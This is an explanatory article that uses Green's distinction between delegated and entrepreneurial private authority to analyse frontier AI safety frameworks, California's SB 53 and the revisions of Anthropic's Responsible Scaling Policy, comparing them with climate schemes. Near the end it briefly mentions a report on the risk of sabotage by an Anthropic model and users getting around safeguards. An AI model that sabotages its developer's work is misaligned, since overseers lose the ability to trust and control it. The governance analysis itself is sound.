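# Delegated and entrepreneurial private authority in frontier AI safety rules

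## Who writes the safety rules for frontier AI

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Since 2023, the companies that build these models have written many of the rules on how to test them for dangerous abilities, how to guard them against theft and when to hold one back. Later, some governments asked companies for promises and some passed laws, including laws that require companies to keep writing their own rules. A safety rule for frontier AI may therefore rest on a company's own decision, a promise to a government, a statute or a mixture of these, and its wording may be much the same in every case. Scholars of international relations developed terms for telling such rules apart by studying areas like forestry, fishing and carbon markets, where private bodies were writing rules well before anyone wrote them for AI.

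### Developers, frameworks and thresholds

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Because a law needs a more precise definition, *California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) uses computing power as its measure. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. The law places its heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, which also had, together with their affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

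Computing power is an imperfect measure of capability. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the developer Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. He was referring to single training runs, and California also counts later modifications, so the legal totals may be higher. Still, a developer can be at the frontier while some of its best models fall below the statutory threshold. The legislators expected some drift, and they required the state's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions.

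A safety framework is a published document in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the twelve frameworks published at the time in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve describe safeguards on the release of a model. Eleven cover the security of model weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy to run the model. Nine set capability thresholds, the levels of a dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards or other action.

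Thresholds give a framework its if-then form. For example, under a slightly simplified version of one threshold in the second version of OpenAI's framework, if a model can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, OpenAI will not release the model until its safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm.

Under the framework, OpenAI decides where that line sits, whether a particular model has crossed it, and how much reduction is sufficient. Other companies have drawn the line elsewhere. Anthropic's version 2.2 put it at significant help for people with something like an undergraduate science degree, and also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. Magic, a company that builds coding models, described a level at which a non-expert could synthesize a viable pandemic agent, or an expert could synthesize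 a novel biological threat. A model might well cross OpenAI's and Anthropic's lines without reaching Magic's.

### Why a rule-maker needs followers

On the traditional view in international relations, only states have the authority to make rules. Hall and Biersteker, in *The emergence of private authority in the international system*, trace this view to the sociologist Max Weber, who saw the claim to a monopoly on legitimate force as the essence of the state. Their own definition of authority is looser and doesn't require the rule-maker to be a government. They argue that authority differs from plain power because it is legitimate, meaning that one side claims a right to make the rules and the other accepts, without coercion, that it ought to follow them. This acceptance may come from persuasion, trust, or even apathy.

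Authority in this sense is a relation between two parties, so publishing a rule, however sensible, is not enough to create it. The political scientist Jessica Green (2016) concludes in *Blurred Lines* that rule-makers have no authority until someone decides to follow their rules.

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model compresses text before the later stages of its training. He proposed that developers adopt common limits based on this and other measurements, and that they hold at each limit until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to go on. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's own curve, welcoming work on shared measures, and listing three drawbacks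 of loss as the basis for a limit. Anthropic had shown interest, but Pachocki's limits were still only a proposal. They would gain authority only if developers began to treat them as binding.

On this account, a single company's framework is hard to class as private authority, because the company that writes the rules is also the one that follows them. The authority relation appears when we look across companies. METR introduced the idea of such a framework in 2023, and by December 2025 a dozen developers had one. They mostly adopted the form from METR and each other: tests, thresholds, safeguards and a procedure for updates. Each company still set its own specific thresholds, such as those for biological weapons. This is private rule-making that others follow, but the shared rules mostly cover the structure of a framework.

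### Authority that states grant and authority that they do not

Private authority exists when non-state actors, such as companies, trade associations, charities or professional bodies, make rules or set standards that others adopt. *Rethinking Private Authority* (Green, 2014) divides it into two types according to where the authority comes from.

Delegated authority is private authority that a state or group of states has granted and can in principle withdraw. Green's environmental cases are mostly treaties whose member states gave private bodies part of the work of implementing them. Entrepreneurial authority is private authority that non-state actors create without a state's grant, by persuading others to follow their rules. Suppose a group of charities writes a standard for sustainable fishing, and fishing companies adopt it. No government told the charities to write the standard, and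 their authority grows or shrinks with the number of companies that adopt it.

The idea of private authority took shape in the late 1990s. *Private Authority and International Affairs* (Haufler, Porter and Cutler 1999) gathered cases of firms that set international rules for themselves and others where governments would not or could not. *The Emergence of Private Authority in Global Governance* (Hall and Biersteker 2002) extended the idea beyond business to religious movements and mafias. Its editors asked whether states had delegated their authority, enabled others to take it up, or lost it through inaction.

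Green's division lets us answer that last question one rule at a time. Green found that states delegated to private actors at a low but steady rate over about fifty years of environmental treaties, while most entrepreneurial rules dated from the two decades before the book. Both kinds of authority depend on consent. The chapter *A Theory of Private Authority* names expertise as a main reason for giving it, since people defer to a private rule-maker who knows something useful that they do not. This applies fairly well to frontier AI, where few people outside the developers have worked closely with their newest models. But expertise does not distinguish the two kinds of authority, because an expert body may take on a task either at a state's request or unasked.

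Private and public authority can coexist, and companies do not simply gain whatever governments lose. Green and Auld (2016), in *Unbundling the Regime Complex*, argue that private rules interact with public ones and can make the combined rules better at solving problems. Srivastava and Bullock (2024), in *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, likewise count corporations among the "governors" of world politics, and expect them to cooperate and quarrel with states rather than replace them. The short history of frontier safety rules fits this view fairly well.

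### From the first frameworks to enforcement

- September 2023: the first company framework appears, by METR's dating, and other developers begin to publish theirs.
- May 2024: sixteen companies agree at the AI Seoul Summit to publish frameworks; four more join later.
- July 2025: the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI appears, with measures on risk levels for its signatories.
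- September 2025: Governor Gavin Newsom signs SB 53, which obliges large frontier developers in California to write, publish and follow a framework.
- January 2026: SB 53 takes effect, and California's attorney general can seek penalties for violations.

In the findings of SB 53, California's legislators acknowledged that the major developers had already voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry best practice. They wrote that reporting had to be mandatory because some developers' reporting was inconsistent or insufficient. They did not write their own framework to replace the companies' versions. A large developer's framework in California is now both a private text and a legal obligation, and the details of the law determine which kind of authority supports each part.

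### What depends on the source of a rule

Suppose the company that wrote the biological weapons threshold wants to loosen it. If the rule is purely the company's own, the company can revise the document and publish the new version. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison provide for updates. Updates are reasonable because developers are still learning what the risks are and how to test for them, and a threshold that looked right in 2023 may look wrong three years later. But the clause that lets a company correct a mistake also lets it drop an inconvenient rule, and an outsider may find it hard to tell which has happened. A state that has delegated the writing of the rule can attach conditions to changes or take the task back. California's legislators imposed only a limited condition. A large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new text and a justification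 within 30 days, but it does not need anyone's permission.

The source of a rule also determines who can hold the company accountable. A developer that breaks a purely voluntary framework may lose customers, staff or reputation, but no public official can punish the breach itself unless another law covers it, such as one against misleading statements. In California, the attorney general can now punish a breach under SB 53, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, as the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) explains. For a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for a single violation is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, and for the biggest developers it is much less. Being answerable to a prosecutor is a real change, but it is unclear how much it changes a company's behavior when a lot of money is at stake.

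Safety rules for frontier AI may also cost developers a lot of money, and they cost the most when they apply. If a model crosses a threshold, the developer may have to delay a release it has already paid for while its competitors carry on. The most expensive promise to keep is to stop developing a model, and only eight of the twelve frameworks set conditions for doing so. An entrepreneurial rule lasts as long as its followers think they should follow it. Pachocki's limits would be tested the first time a developer was ready to pass one and suspected that another developer already had. If the limits were voluntary, the developer could decide that circumstances had changed and go ahead.

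Under a legal duty, it could not do so without breaking the law, at least until legislators repealed the duty or officials stopped enforcing it. This is the main attraction of state backing, but it is easy to overrate. States can lose interest, and Hall and Biersteker also raise the possibility that powerful private interests capture the state and have it promote their policies. The content of the rule matters too. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework but lets the developer choose the thresholds in it. A company that sets its biological weapons threshold very high can comply fully with the law and hardly ever have to act.

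## How to tell which kind of authority a rule rests on

Because the wording of a safety rule seldom reveals where its authority comes from, sorting such rules takes facts about who did what, and when. Five questions bring out most of them:

1. Who wrote the rule?
2. Whom does it bind?
3. Did a state grant the task, and if so, when?
4. What did the state fix, and what did it leave open?
5. Who can approve the rule, amend it, punish a breach or revoke the task?

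The question about a grant matters most, because a grant makes authority delegated rather than entrepreneurial. The other four questions help check that answer and, where there is a grant, show how substantial it is. Green's book has a chapter on each of two climate schemes, one a case of delegated authority and the other of entrepreneurial authority. Both cases are clear enough to show what a good answer to each question looks like.

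### Two climate schemes

The Clean Development Mechanism belonged to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty under which developed countries accepted limits on their greenhouse gas emissions. It let those countries meet part of their targets by paying for cuts in developing countries, where cuts would in theory cost less. Each metric ton of carbon dioxide avoided, or the equivalent in another gas, earned one credit. The trouble is that nobody can observe what a country would have emitted without, say, a new wind farm, and the buyer and the seller of a credit both gain from an optimistic guess. So the scheme put private auditors between them. Green (2008), in *Delegation and Accountability in the Clean Development Mechanism*, sets out the sequence:

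1. The project's backers write a design document that estimates how much it will reduce emissions.
2. A private auditor checks the document and makes a recommendation.
3. The Executive Board, whose members represent the treaty's member states, registers the project or refuses it.
4. Once the project is running, a different auditor verifies the reductions.
5. The Board issues the credits.

By April 2008 there were eighteen accredited auditors. Most were private companies that specialized in work like inspection, testing and certification.

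The Greenhouse Gas Protocol is a set of accounting rules, not a treaty, that companies can use to work out their emissions, including those from the electricity they buy and from their suppliers. The World Resources Institute, an environmental nonprofit, and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development, a nonprofit business association, published the first edition in September 2001. *Private Standards in the Climate Regime* (Green 2010) traces how the rules spread, and *Governing the Greenhouse Gas Protocol* (Cullenward 2026) describes who controls them now. Cullenward sits on the Protocol's standards board and has filed a formal complaint alleging breaches of its governance rules, so he knows the process well but is also a party to a dispute about it.

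### Who wrote the rule, and whom does it bind?

Drafting records are a better guide to authorship than title pages. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a network of national standards institutes, publishes a standard for company emissions as ISO 14064-1, so the cover suggests that ISO wrote it. ISO had planned to write its own method, but the people behind the Greenhouse Gas Protocol spent about five years persuading it to use theirs. Green found that the standard ISO eventually adopted was almost identical to the Protocol, except mainly that ISO requires an outside check. A long list of contributors can also mislead. The first edition of the Protocol named over 300 contributors from some 200 organizations, but the two nonprofits ran the process and published the result.

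In the Clean Development Mechanism, governments negotiated the main rules. Project backers could propose a new method for estimating emission cuts, but the Board had to accept it before they could use it. The auditors wrote very little of the rules, and their authority was to judge whether projects met them. Calling a scheme "delegated" is therefore incomplete without saying what the state delegated.

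Finding out whom a rule binds requires its scope clause and some evidence that the people in its scope follow it. Proposing a project under the Clean Development Mechanism was voluntary, but anyone who wanted its credits had to follow the Board's rules. The rules also bound the auditors. An auditor accredited for transport projects had to apply again before assessing a forestry project.

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol binds much more loosely. A company that claims to have followed it must meet a minimum set of requirements, marked in the text with the word "shall", but the Protocol has no system for monitoring compliance and no penalty for failing to comply. The common mistake here is to count schemes that are only compatible with the Protocol as users of it. The Protocol's website listed the two together, so Green left the compatible schemes out of her count. She still found that virtually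 every emissions registry she could identify had adopted the Protocol, built on it, recommended it or declared its own method consistent with it. But only one of the seven working emissions trading schemes used it, because the others measured emissions by facility or project rather than by company. The Protocol has since spread much further among companies, and Cullenward puts its users at over 90 percent of the Fortune 500.

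### What did the state grant, and what did it fix?

A grant of authority leaves a record, such as a treaty article, a statute, a contract, or a decision by a body that has a mandate of its own. The record is complete for the Clean Development Mechanism. Article 12 of the Kyoto Protocol created the mechanism, and the Marrakesh Accords of 2001, a later agreement among governments, set out how it would work. The Board then accredited each auditor. Green calls this indirect delegation because the states gave the task to the Board, which gave part of it to private firms. The grant also came well before the Board reviewed its first projects in December 2004.

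No such trail exists for the Greenhouse Gas Protocol. Governments disagreed over emissions trading, which kept company accounting off their agenda, and the secretariat of the UN climate convention had neither the mandate nor the staff to take it up. One episode in 2001 does look like a grant of authority. The US Environmental Protection Agency became a major funder of the Protocol and pledged to use it in Climate Leaders, the agency's voluntary reporting program. According to Green, this reassured companies that the US government would take the rules seriously.

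Government praise for private rules does not delegate authority, though the two are easy to confuse, especially when the government also provides money. Hickmann (2011), in *Private Authority in Global Climate Governance*, restates Green's test for delegated authority, which requires states to transfer decision-making power to private actors. The EPA transferred no such power to the two nonprofits. They had begun work on the rules in the late 1990s and could have continued, with a smaller budget, if the agency had withdrawn its support.

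The terms of a grant of authority show what the state fixed, though separating procedure from substance takes some care. The governments behind the Clean Development Mechanism, and the Board acting for them, fixed a good deal of both. A project had to cut emissions below what would have happened without it (additionality). Its backers had to consult the people it affected, publish the design document for 30 days of comment and show that they had considered the comments. The auditor could not choose these conditions and only judged whether a particular project met them, which was often hard.

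States fixed nothing in the Greenhouse Gas Protocol when it first appeared. Many laws go further and look detailed but still settle little, so a law's length is a poor measure of how much legislators decided. A statute can run to dozens of pages on filing dates, definitions and fines while leaving the company to pick the one number that matters, as California's SB 53 does with capability thresholds.

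### Who can approve, amend, punish or revoke?

Different bodies often hold these four powers, so it helps to look for each one separately. In the Clean Development Mechanism, the Executive Board held nearly all of them. It could register a project, demand changes or reject it, regardless of the auditor's recommendation, and there was no appeal. Green examined the 752 projects that came before the Board between December 2004 and June 2007. The Board registered 81 percent without asking for changes and opened a formal review of 52 projects. That seems a reasonable pattern for an attentive principal, since a Board that approved everything or redid every audit would have gained little from delegating. The Board could also revoke an auditor's accreditation, although by 2008 it had never done so.

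Two private bodies control the Greenhouse Gas Protocol and can change its rules without a government's consent. Under the governance structure that began in 2024, at least two-thirds of the Independent Standards Board, which had eleven members in April 2026, must vote for a change to a standard. A Steering Committee then checks that the Board followed the proper procedure. Cullenward classified thirteen of the two bodies' twenty-two members as coming from business or finance, and three as coming from government or standard-setting.

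A government that uses the Protocol can stop using it, but this is much weaker than a power to revoke. An auditor that lost its accreditation would have lost its role in the Clean Development Mechanism altogether. But if California dropped the Protocol from its law, the same people would go on writing the same standard for everyone else.

### Orchestration, enforced self-regulation and recognition

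The five questions have mixed answers for some arrangements, such as orchestration. In *Two Logics of Indirect Governance*, Abbott, Genschel and colleagues (2015) use this term when a government or international body enlists willing private actors in a shared goal and supports them, but cannot command them. A principal that delegates authority can also take it away, whereas an orchestrator can only offer support such as money, guidance and endorsement, or threaten to withhold it. For example, the World Health Organization used the rise of the internet to enlist new networks that spread information about disease outbreaks, even though some states wanted to keep a monopoly on reporting them. Those states accepted the arrangement only after it had proved useful against the SARS epidemic.

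Orchestration and delegation also tend to fail differently. A principal can pick the most capable agent and control it through contracts and monitoring, so the main danger is that the agent is able to do the job properly but unwilling. An orchestrator has to pick partners who already share its goal, and they may not be capable of achieving it. Abbott and colleagues give the example of foreign donors in postwar Kosovo, who worked through multi-ethnic local groups. Because these groups were committed to reconciliation, they had little influence on either side.

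The EPA's support for the Greenhouse Gas Protocol comes close to orchestration, because the agency helped fund the work and endorsed the result but could not order the nonprofits to do anything. It is unclear who enlisted whom, since the nonprofits had started without the agency.

Enforced self-regulation involves much more compulsion. The criminologist John Braithwaite proposed it in 1982 as a middle course between detailed government rules and trusting companies. The government would compel each company to write rules suited to its own business. A public agency would approve them, or send them back if they were too lax, and the company's own inspectors would do most of the enforcement. The state could punish a company for breaking the rules it had written. SB 53 is similar but doesn't require an agency to approve the rules.

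Enforced self-regulation differs from ordinary delegation, though one could call it delegation because the state sets the task in advance and keeps the power to punish. An agent normally agrees to take on a task and often gains some power over other people, as the auditors did over project backers. Under enforced self-regulation, the law requires a company to write a rule that binds only that company.

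Recognition occurs when a private body has already written a rule and the state then gives it some effect. Recognition is strong if following the rule counts as legal compliance, and weak if it does not. Green's 2016 study of carbon offsets, the credits that companies buy to cancel out their emissions, suggests that weak recognition is more common. Among 41 countries whose climate policies allowed offsets, twelve used private offset standards, but only Canada, Switzerland and the United States did so in mandatory programs. Australia, for example, accepted credits under two private standards in a voluntary program that certified companies and products as carbon neutral.

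Cullenward reports that the European Union and California have begun to build the Greenhouse Gas Protocol into mandatory climate disclosure. This is strong recognition wherever a company meets its legal duty by following the Protocol. The recognition came long after the nonprofits published their first edition, so it cannot have given them the task of writing the Protocol.

Dates can also reveal delegation behind what looks like recognition. California's carbon market accepted offsets from the Climate Action Reserve, a private body, which also looked like strong recognition. But the state legislature had itself created the Reserve's predecessor to help businesses prepare for coming regulation. Green regards that as a form of delegation, though it can't be seen from the current law alone.

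| Arrangement | Who writes the rule | Whom it binds | The state's grant | What the state fixes | Who holds the powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | The state, or its agent within set limits | Those inside the state's scheme | Yes, before the work begins | The task and its limits | The state can overrule the agent and revoke the task |
| Entrepreneurial authority | A private body | Those who choose to follow | None | Nothing | The private body amends; followers can leave |
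| Orchestration | A private body with state support | Usually those who choose to follow | Invitation and support only | Conditions on its support | The private body amends; the state can withdraw support |
| Enforced self-regulation | Each company | That company | A legal duty to write | That rules must exist, and often their topics | The state punishes and may also approve |
| Strong recognition | A private body | Those the law covers | None when the body wrote the rule | That following the rule satisfies the law | The private body amends; the state punishes and can end recognition |
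| Weak recognition | A private body | Volunteers | None when the body wrote the rule | The rule's place in a voluntary program | The private body amends; the state can end recognition |

### Rules a company writes only for itself

In 1997 the oil company BP announced that it would cut its emissions to 10 percent below their 1990 level by 2010, partly through an internal trading scheme. It had no uniform way of measuring those emissions, so it developed a reporting protocol within months. No state had asked for these rules or set any part of them, and BP could amend or scrap them at any time. The rules bound only BP, but they otherwise look like entrepreneurial authority.

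A company has private authority only if outsiders defer to its rules. In 1997 no one outside BP deferred to its protocol, so BP had a policy, perhaps a very good one, but no private authority. Its managers could make their own staff follow the protocol, but that is the ordinary authority of an employer.

BP and the cement company Holcim each measured emissions with in-house methods, which had no authority over other firms while they stayed in-house. This changed when other organizations joined in. In October 1998 BP, General Motors, Monsanto and the World Resources Institute published a pledge to develop a joint protocol for measuring emissions, which laid the foundations for the Greenhouse Gas Protocol. Holcim found seven different methods in use among its own holdings and decided to work with the two nonprofits, and its early work went into the shared standard.

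A frontier developer's safety framework starts out where BP's protocol did in 1997. It can gain authority if other developers adopt it, but resemblance alone does not prove adoption, since two developers who read the same research might independently settle on similar thresholds. Green faced a similar doubt, that companies using the Greenhouse Gas Protocol might only have been doing what they would have done anyway. She answered that adoption took sustained and costly work, such as choosing a baseline year and gathering data from across the company. She also checked the order of events and found that the registries she studied all came after the Protocol. The same two checks would work for AI, by establishing whether the second developer made a costly change and whether it did so after the first had published.

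Customers and investors can also turn one company's rule into a rule for others. The Carbon Disclosure Project, a nonprofit that collects emissions data for large investors, strongly recommended the Greenhouse Gas Protocol to the companies it surveyed, and more than half of them used it. Similarly, a bank that buys AI services could require all its suppliers to meet the thresholds in one developer's framework. That developer's competitors would then have to meet those thresholds if they wanted the bank's business.

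A state can also fully recognize a private rule, but only by applying it to developers it did not already cover. A law that makes a developer obey its own framework gives the state authority over that developer, but it gives the developer no authority over its rivals. If the law instead required every developer to meet thresholds that one of them had written, the state would be fully recognizing a private rule, and the company that wrote it would have a good deal of power.

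### One scheme, several tasks

A fair objection to this two-way division is that most real schemes contain some of each kind. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the standard example of entrepreneurial authority, took government money early on and now has a place in binding law. Abbott and colleagues also find that there is no sharp boundary between delegation and orchestration and that governments often combine them. For instance, a government formally grants an independent central bank its powers, but if it later wants lower interest rates, it may only be able to persuade. If most cases fall on a continuum, two labels will misdescribe many of them.

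It is best to classify writing the rule, approving it, checking compliance and punishing violations separately, rather than label the whole scheme. Green's later paper, *Transnational delegation in global environmental governance* (2018), supports this. It analyzes delegation by policy function, meaning a particular job that a treaty assigns, and finds very different patterns than a treaty-by-treaty analysis does. Bradley and Kelley (2008), who study delegation to international bodies, likewise distinguish eight types of authority that states may grant, including legislative, monitoring and enforcement authority.

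The climate schemes are easier to describe task by task. In the Clean Development Mechanism, states and their Board approved the rules and issued the credits themselves, but delegated the checking. With the Greenhouse Gas Protocol in California, private bodies write and amend the accounting rules, while the state makes reporting compulsory. Separating the tasks is more useful than just calling that arrangement "mixed", because it shows that a state can end up enforcing a standard it has no power to amend.

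These distinctions are still not always clear. Auditors have to interpret a rule to check compliance with it, and an auditor who decides what counts as additional in enough borderline cases is partly writing the rule. It can also be hard to tell whether a principal can revoke authority, because it may hold that power on paper but be unable to use it in practice. Abbott and colleagues point to weapons contracts, which governments rarely cancel, however late or over budget they run, because changing suppliers is costly and embarrassing. The Executive Board of the Clean Development Mechanism faced a similar difficulty on a smaller scale. Only two auditors were accredited in mining and in metal production, so they were bound to review each other's work. Green worried that they might go easy on each other in the hope of a favor in return. The Board could have revoked either auditor's accreditation,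 but the other would then have had to check its own work.

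## Frameworks that companies wrote on their own

On 19 September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from a frontier developer. METR had introduced the general idea that year, but no law required a company to act on it. Anthropic itself chose which dangers to cover, which safeguards to include and how to word the policy. Like BP's emissions protocol, the policy at first gave the company that wrote it no authority over anyone else.

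Looking back on the policy, Anthropic (2026) said it had hoped other developers would introduce similar policies, which might then become voluntary industry standards or inform later laws. Whether Anthropic gained any authority depends on what the other developers copied, when they copied it and what they gave up to do so.

### How the frameworks spread

Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. That is about right for OpenAI, which published in December 2023, but Google DeepMind took longer and published in May 2024. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, counts eleven companies in all that followed Anthropic, including Naver in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Cohere in Canada.

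The early followers copied the basic mechanism of capability thresholds. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, every framework in METR's first comparison, in August 2024, used them. The thresholds covered dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Some later followers left thresholds out. Conditions for halting development, the costliest part of Anthropic's original policy, were among the parts that spread least, and were missing from a third of the twelve frameworks in METR's 2025 comparison.

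There is some evidence that companies have copied safeguards that cost money to run. Anthropic reports that some have built classifiers, systems that detect and block dangerous requests, similar to its own defenses against biological weapons. A company is unlikely to take on that expense just to look cooperative, but Anthropic has an interest in saying that others followed its lead.

Some of the resemblance between the frameworks has explanations other than Anthropic's example. Companies could take the idea directly from METR or compare methods in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Frameworks published after May 2024 may reflect the promises companies made at that month's AI Seoul Summit more than Anthropic's example. Google DeepMind published its framework only days before the summit. OpenAI's framework is therefore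 the clearest case of one developer following another unprompted.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), explains how he thinks one company's practice influences others. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the employers they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those employers almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and sees similar effects through customers and the media. His account fairly describes how entrepreneurial authority can grow without anyone giving orders, but it rests on his own recollection, and he has more reason than anyone to believe it. Amodei also concedes that the effect is strongest when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

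### What the first version required

Version 1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which became stricter as models became more dangerous. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because Anthropic did not yet know what protection such models would need. The company would pause development and deployment if a model was going to reach the next level before the matching safeguards were ready.

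The policy also required Anthropic to test its models every three months, devote a set share of computing power to drawing out their full abilities, and keep a sixfold margin of scale between a tested model and the dangerous level.

Williams and Freund trace how the exception to Anthropic's promise to pause changed across versions of its policy. At first Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it. Version 2.0, in October 2024, made the exception much wider. Anthropic might now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. A competitor's carelessness could therefore release Anthropic from most of what it had promised, though Anthropic would then press the US government to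 act.

### Breaking a rule and then changing it

Anthropic published a list of its own shortfalls after the first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, and the tests in one domain were not designed to show the sixfold margin. It had also replaced some of the specified tests without updating the policy. Anthropic judged that these shortfalls posed minimal risk.

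Version 2.0 then extended the testing interval from three months to six and replaced the sixfold margin with informal estimates. Anthropic's reasons were sensible, since rushing makes tests worse and nobody could measure the margin with confidence. Still, the same company had written the rule, broken it, judged the breach harmless and relaxed the rule. Outsiders knew about the breach only because Anthropic told them.

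A footnote in version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, raises the same difficulty. Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards that month. Previously, the only insiders that ASL-3 security did not have to protect against were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The footnote extended this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger from biological weapons came from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. This may well be correct, but a company that could not secure its models against its own staff in time would have made the same change.

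### What version 3.0 removed and added

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and rewrote the whole policy. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the industry. Several of the company's old commitments became industry recommendations.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
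| Safeguards not ready | Pause, unless a competitor is passing the threshold unprotected | No general promise to pause; delay in certain competitive situations |
| More dangerous future models | Stricter ASLs, partly undefined | A strong argument for safety, as a recommendation to the industry |
| Theft of model weights by hostile states | Left to the future ASL-4 standard | A recommendation to the industry |
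| Automated AI research | Two thresholds, the lower one at the work of an entry-level researcher | One threshold, at a doubling of the pace of AI progress |
| Public reporting | Reports tied to particular models | Risk Reports every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap |

A Risk Report assesses the overall danger from Anthropic's models, including some it uses only internally, and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. The Roadmap is a list of public goals that Anthropic will grade itself against but does not treat as hard commitments. For example, one goal was to find more ways around its biological weapons classifiers than all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that it met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early.

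Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections, so the rewrite weakened only its promises about the future. As Williams and Freund point out, Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards that it could lower if its competitors were lax, but now starts from weaker ones that it strengthens if its competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic will also make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is much better and Anthropic could match it at similar cost. This gives other developers a little influence over Anthropic's rules, though Anthropic decides when the condition applies.

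Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that its thresholds had proved hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that it supported also produced ambiguous results. Some of the higher safeguards might also be impossible for one company to implement alone. The research organization RAND had concluded that its top security level for model weights was not currently achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies.

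The dates allow a less charitable reading, that Anthropic dropped a commitment because it was becoming hard to meet. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of the two AI research thresholds, but admitted that it was becoming difficult to rule this out with confidence. Two weeks later it removed that threshold, along with its promise to make an affirmative case for safety once a model crossed it. Anthropic had not simply ignored the danger, since it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 without waiting for a firm answer, but nobody outside the company could have made it keep the threshold.

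### Whether the old promise was ever binding

Some critics concluded that Anthropic had made its promise to pause look firmer than it was, and that the promise was never binding because Anthropic could drop it. Williams and Freund agree that many people had read it as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. They say they thought a pause was unlikely even before the rewrite.

Anthropic replies that it always planned the policy as a living document. The first version did commit the company to regular updates, so careful readers had notice that the policy would change, but they could not know from this which changes to expect. A developer might reasonably change its test for a dangerous model every few months, and readers who expected that could still be surprised when it withdrew the main consequence of failing the test.

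The history of ASL-3 suggests that Anthropic's promise to pause influenced what the company did while the required safeguards were affordable. Anthropic credits the policy with pushing it to build better classifiers, and it put the ASL-3 safeguards in place at what it calls a reasonable cost. It withdrew the promise when it expected the next safeguards to be far more expensive, before it had to choose between paying for them and stopping.

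There is a good argument that the old promise also did some harm, because crossing a threshold could trigger a pause, which gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed one. Williams and Freund therefore prefer an open change of policy to a promise the company would not keep, and they came to view the rewrite more favorably than they had at first. The drawback is that admitting a model has crossed a threshold now has fewer consequences.

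Anthropic also points to the new Risk Reports and external review. External review is compulsory only if a report covers a model past the AI research threshold and Anthropic has redacted important information from the report. Version 3.2, released in April 2026, strengthened external review a little by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps choose Anthropic's board, request a review and approve the reviewers.

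Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without adding any new reporting. If other companies do this, it would be further evidence of Anthropic's authority, because they would still be following its lead.

### The threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026, sometimes tightening some requirements while loosening others. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, requires the company to disclose every redaction in a public Risk Report. It also lets the company show the full report to as few as 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance.

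The most important revisions concerned the threshold for automated AI research. AI could speed up the work of building better AI, which would then speed up the work further, until every other risk arrives faster than people can prepare for it. Under version 3.4, a developer reaches this threshold if its models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if Anthropic were to "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving at double the normal rate, plausibly in large part because of automated research.

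Doubling the rate means fitting two years of normal progress into one. Suppose that in a normal year the computing power used in training triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective scale grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. A developer progressing at double the rate would increase effective scale by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81 in a single year. Doubling researchers' productivity might produce a much smaller increase.

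In version 3.4, Anthropic also decided that it would not count if AI did much more of the work but only made up for a slowdown in other sources of progress. Its reason was that overall progress might then continue at the same rate rather than accelerate.

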